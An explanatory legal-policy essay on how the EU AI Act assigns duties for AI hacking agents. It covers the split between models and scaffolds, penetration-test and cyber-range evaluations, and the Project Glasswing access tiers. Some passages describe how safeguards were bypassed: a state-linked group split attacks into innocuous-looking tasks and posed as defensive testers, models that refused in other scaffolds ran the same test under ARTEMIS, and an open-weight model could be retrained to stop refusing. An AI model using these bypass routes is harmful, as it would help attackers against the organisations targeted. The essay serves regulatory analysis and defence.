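# Who must prevent harm when an AI model is built into a hacking agent: the model-system distinction in AI regulation

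## How a language model becomes a hacking agent, and who builds each part

A cyber agent is software that carries out hacking tasks with little human direction. Its two main parts are a model and a scaffold. The model is a trained network that turns an input into an output, and in most current agents it is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it instructions, runs the commands it produces and stores its notes. Different people often make the two parts, and someone else may aim the finished agent at a target. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems that people build from them. Both sets matter for a cyber agent, because its ability to do damage may appear only once the model and scaffold are combined.

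### The model and the scaffold

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems, which consist of the model plus whatever else makes it usable. A model may give someone the exact commands for finding weaknesses in a web server, but it cannot run them or see what the server sends back. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, conclude that a language model is not by itself an agent because it lacks, at minimum, memory that lasts between calls and tools for acting on its surroundings.

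The scaffold supplies both through a loop. It sends the model a prompt containing the goal, the available tools and any rules. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command on a real computer, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as plan, act, observe and repeat, and does not count a system without it as an agent. The loop allows an agent to try another action when one fails.

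In a simple design, memory is just a longer prompt. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) describes a "scratchpad" inside the prompt where earlier reasoning and results accumulate. Over hours of work the prompt becomes long and expensive, so many scaffolds divide the job among several agents. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a small research scaffold of this type. A planner tracks the overall work as a tree of tasks and assigns one task at a time. An executor issues the commands for that task, reads the results, corrects its own mistakes and returns a summary. The scaffold then discards that executor and starts a new one. The agents in such a design can all be the same model, called with different prompts. The core of Cochise is 630 lines of code.

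A scaffold also sets limits. Gertler and colleagues distinguish a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and machines an agent can reach, from a permission model, which determines what the agent may do within those bounds without asking a person. The two can fail separately. For example, an agent can delete the wrong files inside an intact sandbox.

Writers disagree about what to call these parts. Reid and colleagues call the program that runs the loop the "harness" and use "scaffold" for the added tools and modules. Gertler and colleagues call the whole layer the "harness". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the code that connects them to the model. The single term "scaffold" is enough for the whole layer when the question is one of legal duty.

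The model and the scaffold are less separate than the two terms imply. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the ability of current agents to how developers train their models, rewarding them for making multi-step plans and using tools successfully. Gertler and colleagues add that developers train models with particular harnesses in mind. A scaffold builder therefore usually starts with a model that the developer has already trained to act as an agent.

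### One authorised penetration test

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, organised one on the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines that people were using. Ten human professionals and several AI agents took part. They could test only a listed set of network addresses, and the university's disclosure policy prohibited destructive or seriously disruptive actions. The university's IT staff monitored the test, and a researcher watched every agent session and could end it by killing the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection.

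The strongest of the agents ran on ARTEMIS, a scaffold that the team wrote for the study. It has a supervisor, which manages the work, a changing set of sub-agents, which do most of it, and a triage module, which checks the findings. The work followed a cycle of scanning, choosing a target, probing it and exploiting what turned up, much as it did for the human testers. Roughly, the labour divided like this:

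| Stage | What the model contributed | What the scaffold contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The content of a long task list | Storage for the list, and tools for consulting and changing it during the run |
| Scanning | The choice of scan and the reading of its results | A machine to run the scan on, and a record of the output |
| Probing | Knowledge of what a weak service looks like | A new sub-agent for each promising target, with instructions fitted to the task; up to eight ran at once |
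| Exploiting | The commands that make use of a weakness | Execution of the commands, and the return of the results for another attempt |
| Reporting | A judgement on whether the finding is real and how serious it is | A compulsory check that the finding is in scope, new and reproducible |
| Carrying on | A summary of progress so far | A cleared memory and a new session that starts from the summary |

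The right-hand column contains little hacking knowledge. Lin and colleagues likewise say that ARTEMIS does not add to what a model knows about security, but improves its planning and execution over a long job in a complicated environment. In its better configuration, the agent submitted eleven findings, nine of them valid, and placed ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The models date from 2025, so the score is now out of date.

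ARTEMIS's mistakes came from both the model and the system around it. In one case, the agent reported that it had logged in with a default password because the model misread the server's success code. The server had only sent it back to the login page. The agent also struggled with a serious flaw that 80% of the human testers found, which required clicking through a graphical screen. ARTEMIS worked through text commands, so this failure was at least partly due to a missing tool.

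The model and the scaffold in the table depend on each other. The supervisor, the sub-agents and the triage module all rely on calls to a model, and the scaffold determines what the model is asked, when, and with what background. The scaffold affected safety behaviour as well as skill. When Lin and colleagues ran the same test through two other scaffolds, Claude Code and MAPTA, the agents refused the task. ARTEMIS met no refusals with the same underlying models, and the team attributes the difference to the scaffolding and the prompts. The test was lawful, so the lack of refusals caused no harm.

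### Single skills and whole operations

Finding a flaw in code and writing a program that exploits it are separate skills. Testers often measure such skills with capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), small puzzle systems that hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness. To attack an organisation, an attacker must also find a way from machine to machine, keep track of stolen passwords and recover when a step fails. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduces a set of simulated networks for testing AI attackers, because many existing tests isolate individual skills from the structure of a real intrusion.

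The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures both. It tests whole operations on cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks whose hosts, services and weaknesses form a chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of a corporate network, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and was the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and had also completed a second range that no earlier model had completed. By August, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could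 get nearly all the way through "The Last Ones".

These ranges are easier to attack than real networks. The attacker starts with access to the network, there are no active defenders, and setting off alarms has no consequences for the agent. For that reason, AISI limited its April conclusion to small, weakly defended company networks. The university test used real machines, but the IT staff knew about it and allowed flagged actions that they would normally have blocked.

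A failed run on a range is also hard to interpret. The Decoder notes that AISI's tests cannot show whether a model failed because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a plan going over a long attack. This matters for regulation because a scaffold with a task list and a memory might make up for weak planning, and whoever adds it may not have trained the model.

### Who makes, joins and uses the parts

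All these cases involve three roles. The model developer trains the model and releases it. The scaffold builder connects a model to a scaffold. The deployer uses the finished system under their own authority. In the university test, the model developers were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Stanford-led research team both built and deployed the scaffold. The roles overlapped because the ARTEMIS sub-agents ran on a modified copy of Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, so OpenAI supplied part of the scaffold as well as several of the models. The team then published ARTEMIS, so anyone can download it and deploy a scaffold they did not write.

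One firm can train the model, build the scaffold and run the agent. Anthropic did all three when its staff used its model to search for unknown flaws in open-source software, as *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. The scaffold was simple. Staff put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, started Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and gave it a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. A final agent then checked whether the bug report was real and interesting.

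Attackers can also combine roles by building the agent they use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored, that built its own framework around Claude Code. The group aimed it at roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed break-ins. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main escalations. The framework tracked the whole attack and split it into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for security firms doing defensive testing.

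Here the attackers were both the scaffold builder and the deployer. Anthropic was the model developer and had also made the coding agent inside the attackers' scaffold. It could ban the group's accounts because the group was using its service. There would have been no account to ban if the group had used an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers fixed by training) anyone can download and run without the developer. On "The Last Ones", open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones in August 2026.

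Attackers don't have to write their own scaffold, either. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Google's threat intelligence group, reported that a China-linked actor probed a Japanese technology firm using two existing frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, and an existing memory system, Graphiti. It is unclear whether combining ready-made tools in this way counts as building a scaffold or only using one.

### Duties before harm and blame after it

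The law can impose different kinds of duty on these people. One is a hazard obligation, a duty to assess and reduce a danger before harm occurs. A company can breach it even if no attack ever takes place, just as a factory can break fire regulations without having a fire. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes one such obligation. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable models, must manage risks that include a model's autonomous abilities and its use in agents. The Commission does not treat agents as a separate legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply.

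In civil liability, a court decides after a loss whether someone else must pay for it. The decision generally depends on who caused the loss and often on whether they were careless. Criminal guilt allows the state to punish the accused, and for serious offences it usually requires that they acted knowingly or intentionally.

The people most to blame for an attack may not be the ones who should have a duty to prevent it. In the espionage campaign, the attackers are the most to blame, but their guilt does not settle what Anthropic should have tested before it released the model or what safeguards Claude Code should have had. A spy is unlikely to comply with a duty to assess risks in advance, so to prevent harm, that duty has to fall on someone who will comply, even if that person has committed no crime.

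It is hard to say who must act before harm occurs, because no single party made the whole hacking agent. Anthropic had released a general-purpose model and a coding tool. Other developers had published the network scanners and password crackers in the attackers' toolkit as standard software for security testing. The attackers supplied the targets, the false story and the code that connected these parts.

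## What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The AI Act assigns duties according to what someone has made and how they supply or use it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce the large-scale dangers they pose, which include cyber offence under the EU Code of Practice. The Act places very few duties on those who turn a model into a hacking agent or run the agent.

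A large amendment in 2026 kept the AI Act's separate rules for models and systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, changed some of the duties between suppliers, and gave the European Commission direct supervision of some systems as well as of models.

### Models, systems and the people behind them

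The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Those outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A hacking agent easily meets this definition, since its outputs are commands that run on other people's computers.

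Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetical operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much computation, and such a model is small by current standards.

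Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. They guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 97 of the AI Act distinguishes models from systems. As the European Commission quotes it, models are essential parts of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, and the recital gives a user interface as an example. If adding a user interface is enough to turn a model into a system, then adding a scaffold that runs commands and stores results is enough too.

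The Act has no term for the scaffold. A program like Cochise contains no model and infers nothing until someone connects one, so it is hard to call the code alone an AI system. The scaffold and model together are an AI system, which raises the question of who its provider is.

A provider is anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether they charge for it. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. Supply can take two legal forms:

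- Placing on the market is the first time someone supplies a system or model in the EU for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity.
- Putting into service applies only to systems. It means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose.

A security company that builds an agent solely for its own testers can therefore be both provider and deployer. The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly for models. It includes offering a model through an API (a connection that lets other software call the model), as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Internal use can also count if the developer uses the model in a process that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Exemptions for research and for testing before release narrow this definition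 somewhat.

The Act also covers foreign providers who sell into the EU, and foreign providers and deployers of systems whose output people use there. But it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. That exclusion might cover the framework that the state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, although legislators were probably not thinking of a foreign government's hackers when they wrote it.

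### What the model developer owes

Article 53 sets the basic duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give information to anyone who plans to build the model into a system, to help the builder understand what the model can and cannot do. According to the European Commission, this information covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the tools and infrastructure needed for integration, and the type and origin of its training data. Article 53 does not require the builder to tell the developer what the finished system can do.

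Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 as amended (European Commission, *Article 51*), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model should not be classified this way because it is less capable than the most advanced models.

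The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's autonomy and access to tools (point (e)). The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists these alongside the number of users, the size or quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output.

The tools criterion is hard to apply to cyber agents because a model has no tools until someone supplies them. The criterion might cover only tools that the developer supplies, such as code execution in a hosted service. It might also cover tools that outsiders commonly attach, and then a popular hacking scaffold could help put a model in the systemic-risk class. On either reading, the resulting duties fall on the model developer, and the Act has no procedure for designating a scaffold.

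Article 55 then requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to do four things:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
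- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Because the developer must assess risks from the model's "use", it cannot dismiss a hacking agent simply because another company wrote the scaffold. The Article does not specify how many scaffolds the developer must consider, or how good they must be. The Code of Practice gives more detail on testing, but is voluntary. A developer that follows the Code can rely on it to show compliance, but does not get the formal presumption of compliance that an official European standard would bring. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, notes that the Commission had not yet asked for such standards for general-purpose models.

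Developers of free and open-source models need not prepare the documentation for authorities or builders, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must make the model's parameters public, license anyone to use, change and share the model, and not monetise it. These exemptions do not apply to open models with systemic risk, whose developers must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55.

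The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Whether a hacking tool is "high-risk"

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that agents are not necessarily high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is, or is part of, a regulated product under Annex I.

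Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. None of its entries mentions hacking or penetration testing. The law enforcement entry lists five police uses, such as profiling and lie detection, but not breaking into a suspect's device.

The critical infrastructure entry comes closest. It covers AI that serves as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The Commission followed this in draft guidelines published in May 2026, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes as drawing a clear line between a "safety component" and a "cybersecurity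 component". One example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is an AI tool that monitors an electricity grid's communication network for intruders. It is out of scope because it serves only cybersecurity and works separately from the systems that control the physical grid.

That example concerns a defensive tool, and an attacking agent is even harder to fit into the entry because it does not help to run the grid. The argument that a penetration-testing agent is a safety component is weak, although no court has ruled on it. The amended definition includes a component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, and an agent that went wrong on a live control network could do that. But the definition still requires a *component* of a product or AI system, and an outside tester's software is not usually part of the grid. Recital 55 also counts against the argument.

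The product route under Annex I leaves slightly more room for cybersecurity AI to count as high-risk. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the draft guidance on this route names AI for cybersecurity as potentially in scope. To qualify, the system must be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or be such a product itself. The product legislation must also require a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body). A protective module inside a medical device might meet these conditions, but a penetration-testing agent sold on its own normally would not.

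Classification also depends more on the purpose the provider states in the system's instructions, advertising and technical documents than on what buyers do with it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, a system whose intended purpose matches no Annex III use cannot be high-risk under that annex. A builder who advertises an agent for "authorised network testing" has therefore described a purpose outside the list, even if the agent could disable a hospital. The same guidelines treat linked agents as one system when their combined work serves a high-risk purpose, so a builder cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent with such a purpose into a planner and several executors.

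A penetration-testing agent can become high-risk for reasons unrelated to hacking. Suppose a company uses one to send staff fake phishing emails and feeds the results into their performance reviews. Evaluating workers is an Annex III use, so the high-risk rules could apply to the scoring, though they would not apply to the hacking.

These rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

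### What remains for the builder and the deployer

Articles 25 and 26 contain the Act's most developed rules for dividing duties between suppliers and users, and both depend on the high-risk classification. Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system without having developed it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) says this happens when a company puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. Article 26 covers deployers, whose duties include assigning competent people to oversee the system.

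The Digital Omnibus strengthened Article 25. When a new company takes over as provider, the original provider must now supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly prohibiting others from turning its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools and components. People who publish tools under an open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even when their models are open. If hacking agents were high-risk, a scaffold builder could use these provisions to demand information and access from the model developer.

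Article 5 prohibits certain practices regardless of risk class, but hacking is not one of them. The ban on harmful manipulation could cover an agent that deceives people, so a phishing tool is more likely to be prohibited than one that only attacks machines. The European Commission notes that complying with this ban may require safeguards in an agent's design.

The Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5, in force since 2 December 2026, that show how the law can require system builders to guard against foreseeable misuse. One covers AI-generated sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not supply a system intended to produce such material. It also may not supply a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without significant technical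 modification. The recitals to the amending regulation list possible safeguards, including refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The legislators did not impose equivalent duties for cyber attacks.

Article 50 sets transparency duties, which do not make a break-in less likely. A provider must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must make generated text and images detectable as AI-generated. An agent that only scans ports does not deal with people, but one that answers emails during a phishing test might. An agent that writes up its findings generates text, so on a literal reading its provider may have to mark the report. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add such marking.

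Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level. This may be the only duty that applies in every case to a company that sells or uses a penetration-testing agent. The European Commission goes further, saying that systems outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency groups carry no obligations at all. It adds that it expected about 85% of AI systems to face no requirements when it prepared the original proposal.

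The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) can remove even that. Systems released under free and open-source licences fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk or covered by Article 5 or 50. A free scaffold with a model attached is therefore exempt if it neither interacts with people nor generates the kinds of content that Article 50 covers. An agent that generates text may lose the exemption simply by writing up what it found. The exemption applies only to systems, so an open-weight model with systemic risk stays under Article 55. The developer of a free hacking agent may therefore have no duties under the Act, while the developer of the free model inside it must carry out a full risk assessment.

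Gardhouse and colleagues draw a similar contrast for agents in general. They find that the Act itself pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code of Practice requires extensive measures against it. The Code applies to model developers, so more of the burden of preventing misuse falls on them.

### Whether a scaffold modifies the model

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A scaffold builder would therefore have many more obligations if adding a scaffold counted as such a modification.

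Such a change is hard to measure, so the Commission added a numerical indicator. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations:

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Few modifications come near this indicator. Engineers commonly estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. If a team further trains a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of exploit code and attack records, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 10^9, or 6 × 10^20 operations, which is about 1/5,500 of the indicator. The team would need more than five trillion tokens to reach it.

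A scaffold uses no training computation. It can call a model thousands of times during an attack, but the computation for each call only runs the model and doesn't change its parameters.

The test and the indicator therefore suggest different answers for scaffolds. The test is based on effects, and a scaffold can have large ones. In the university penetration test, for example, the choice of scaffold affected whether the agents refused the task. Someone comparing only the behaviour might well call that a change in capability or risk. The indicator is based on the amount of training, and adding a scaffold involves none.

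Supporters of a wider reading could point to Annex XIII(e), under which tool access and autonomy help determine whether a model poses systemic risk. They could argue that a person who adds these has changed something the Act treats as a property of the model. A model's abilities also appear only when someone uses it in some way, so measuring them without any scaffold seems artificial.

The text gives more support to the narrower reading. Recital 97 distinguishes between modifying or fine-tuning a model into a new model and adding components to make it into a system. A scaffold clearly falls into the second category. Annex XIII helps the Commission decide which models need stricter rules, but it does not determine who counts as a model's developer. A scaffold builder can therefore be fairly confident of not becoming a model provider.

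The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission also says that each case needs its own assessment. Still, it calls the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider "exceptional", and says it aims to let most developers build on existing models without excessive burden. That makes sense for a company adapting a model to answer questions about train times. But the same rule applies to a company that retrains an open-weight model to stop refusing to help with attacks and then adds a hacking scaffold. The retraining modifies the model, but almost certainly uses far less than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even above that threshold, the company would have to document only its changes and the new training data.

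### Who supervises whom

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each member state, usually supervise AI systems.

The Digital Omnibus moved supervision of some AI systems to the AI Office. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both the model and the system, or if two providers in the same undertaking (a single economic unit, such as a corporate group) did. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, products under Annex I and some police and financial systems. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

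The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. National authorities supervise all other deployers, so a developer and its customers answer to different regulators for the same product.

The AI Office can order access to these systems, inspect premises, require companies to keep data, and impose fines. If non-compliance continues, it can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months on whether it will.

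When an agent combines one company's model with another's scaffold, the Commission can examine the model and its developer's risk assessment, while a national authority examines the system. The national authority can ask the AI Office to obtain the model's documentation on its behalf. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division between the authorities and could delay intervention. For hacking agents, there are also few system-level duties for an authority to enforce.

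### One agent in three versions

A hypothetical penetration-testing agent called Ferret shows how the rules combine. It scans a network for weaknesses, tries to exploit them and writes a report.

In the commercial version, a company in Lyon sells Ferret by subscription. Its scaffold calls a model with systemic risk that an American developer hosts. Security staff at a bank in Rotterdam run it on the bank's own network. In the free version, volunteers publish Ferret's code under an open-source licence, and a self-employed tester in Vienna downloads it and connects it to an open-weight model on a rented machine. In the developer's version, the American developer writes the scaffold itself and sells the whole agent to the Rotterdam bank.

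The table lists the duties in force in December 2026, assuming that the open-weight model's licence meets the Act's conditions and that Ferret's purpose is ordinary authorised testing.

| Duty | Hosted model, commercial scaffold | Open-weight model, free scaffold | Developer's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model (Article 55) | Model developer. Enforced by the Commission | Model developer, only if the model has systemic risk. Enforced by the Commission | Developer. Enforced by the Commission |
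| Document the model for authorities and builders (Article 53) | Model developer. Enforced by the Commission | Model developer, only if the model has systemic risk. Enforced by the Commission | Developer. Enforced by the Commission |
| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data (Article 53) | Model developer. Enforced by the Commission | Model developer, whatever the risk. Enforced by the Commission | Developer. Enforced by the Commission |
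| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Lyon company and bank. Enforced by national authorities | Tester, unless the open-source exemption applies. Enforced by a national authority | Developer, enforced by the AI Office. Bank, enforced by a national authority |
| Disclose contact with AI and mark generated content, if Ferret does either (Article 50) | Mainly the Lyon company. Enforced by national authorities | Whoever is the provider of the finished agent. Enforced by a national authority | Mainly the developer. Enforced by the AI Office |
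| Meet the high-risk requirements (including Articles 25 and 26) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Assess the finished agent's hacking ability, as a duty on the system's provider | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The last row needs a qualification for the developer's version. The developer has no separate duty to assess Ferret as a system, but Article 55 requires it to assess risks from the use of its model, and it designed and sells Ferret as one such use. It would be hard for the developer to argue that it could not have foreseen this use. In the commercial version, the American developer has the same duty but may never have seen the Lyon company's scaffold.

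If the American developer bought the Lyon company, the AI Office would replace national authorities in supervising the company as Ferret's provider, even if Ferret itself did not change, because the model and the system would then come from the same undertaking. A national authority would still supervise the bank.

The roles are least certain in the free version. The volunteers may have published only scaffold code, which is not clearly an AI system until someone adds a model. If they published it outside any commercial activity, they have not placed it on the market. The tester combined the scaffold with a model and used the result, so the tester may be both provider and deployer of the combined agent. It is unclear whether the open-source exemption covers that agent, because the model and scaffold both have open licences but nobody has released the combination under one. The answer makes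 little practical difference, since neither the volunteers nor the tester would have a duty to assess the danger of an attack.

The duties of the open-weight model's developer depend largely on how much computation went into training. If training took 2 × 10^25 operations, the Act presumes systemic risk, and the developer must assess how people might use the model for hacking. If training took 8 × 10^24 operations and the Commission has not designated the model as posing systemic risk, the developer must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data. In that case, the Act does not require anyone to assess Ferret's hacking ability before the tester runs it.

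Improving the scaffold does not change the builder's duties either. Suppose the Lyon company gives Ferret better planning and memory, and Ferret, which used to find isolated flaws, can now take control of an entire network. The company has not used any training computation, changed Ferret's stated purpose or entered a high-risk area. The American developer may need to revise its risk assessment, but the Act does not require the Lyon company to tell the developer about the improvement.

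## The case for placing the duty on the model developer

Article 55 already places the AI Act's main duty to prevent large-scale hacking on the developers of the most capable models. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) see a gap because agent providers face only general cybersecurity requirements. But the longer article by Gardhouse and colleagues also contains most of the argument for placing the duty on the developer first.

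### Leverage, expertise and numbers

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that deployers can limit misuse to some degree, but think that developers arguably have "far greater leverage". Before anyone connects a model to a scaffold or chooses a target, its developer can decide when to release a capability, who can use it and what safeguards to attach. If the developer withholds the model, nobody can build it into a hacking agent without stealing it. A scaffold builder who refuses to make such an agent has much less effect, because another builder can use the same model.

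The article also draws on American experience with software, where suppliers have sometimes passed responsibility for managing risk to end users. This can fail when those users lack practical control. A bank that deploys a penetration-testing agent can restrict where the agent runs, but cannot change the information about exploits encoded in the model.

Developers also tend to have more technical expertise and money than the companies that build on their models, and they learn what a new model can do before anyone else. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post describing its unreleased Mythos model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

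Another argument is that placing the duty on the model developer avoids wasted effort. Gardhouse and colleagues say that a developer can stop a model from generating prohibited content more reliably than many agent builders can by each adding overlapping safeguards. For hacking, the separate safeguards would also differ in quality, and an attacker would choose the agent with the weakest ones. But a model's safeguards do not always work once it is placed in a scaffold. In the university penetration test, models that refused the task inside Claude Code carried it out inside ARTEMIS.

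Finally, there are few developers to supervise. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names four companies that would face regular audits under a draft US law: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A regulator can get to know four companies well, but it has little hope of finding everyone who might write a scaffold, because the core of one can be as short as Cochise's 630 lines.

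Gardhouse and colleagues still do not put the whole duty on developers. They say developers cannot fully anticipate what a model will do inside a particular agent, and that controlling access to a model does not let them control how others build it into agents once they have it.

### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic used this leverage in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company made this decision because the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and because it expected such abilities to spread before long to people who might not use them safely.

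Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use it for defence, including penetration tests and searches for flaws in their own and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

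In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

Anthropic then began to offer the model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work, and vetted organisations got Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. They differ partly in their classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Part of the developer's control therefore comes from running the service, and a developer that publishes its model's parameters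 gives up much of that control.

Since October, security teams have applied through three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, development of exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
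| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

Anthropic requires a penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access to prove its standing, for example with a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive security certificates and evidence of recent work. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. It also keeps customers' data, with some exceptions, to look for misuse.

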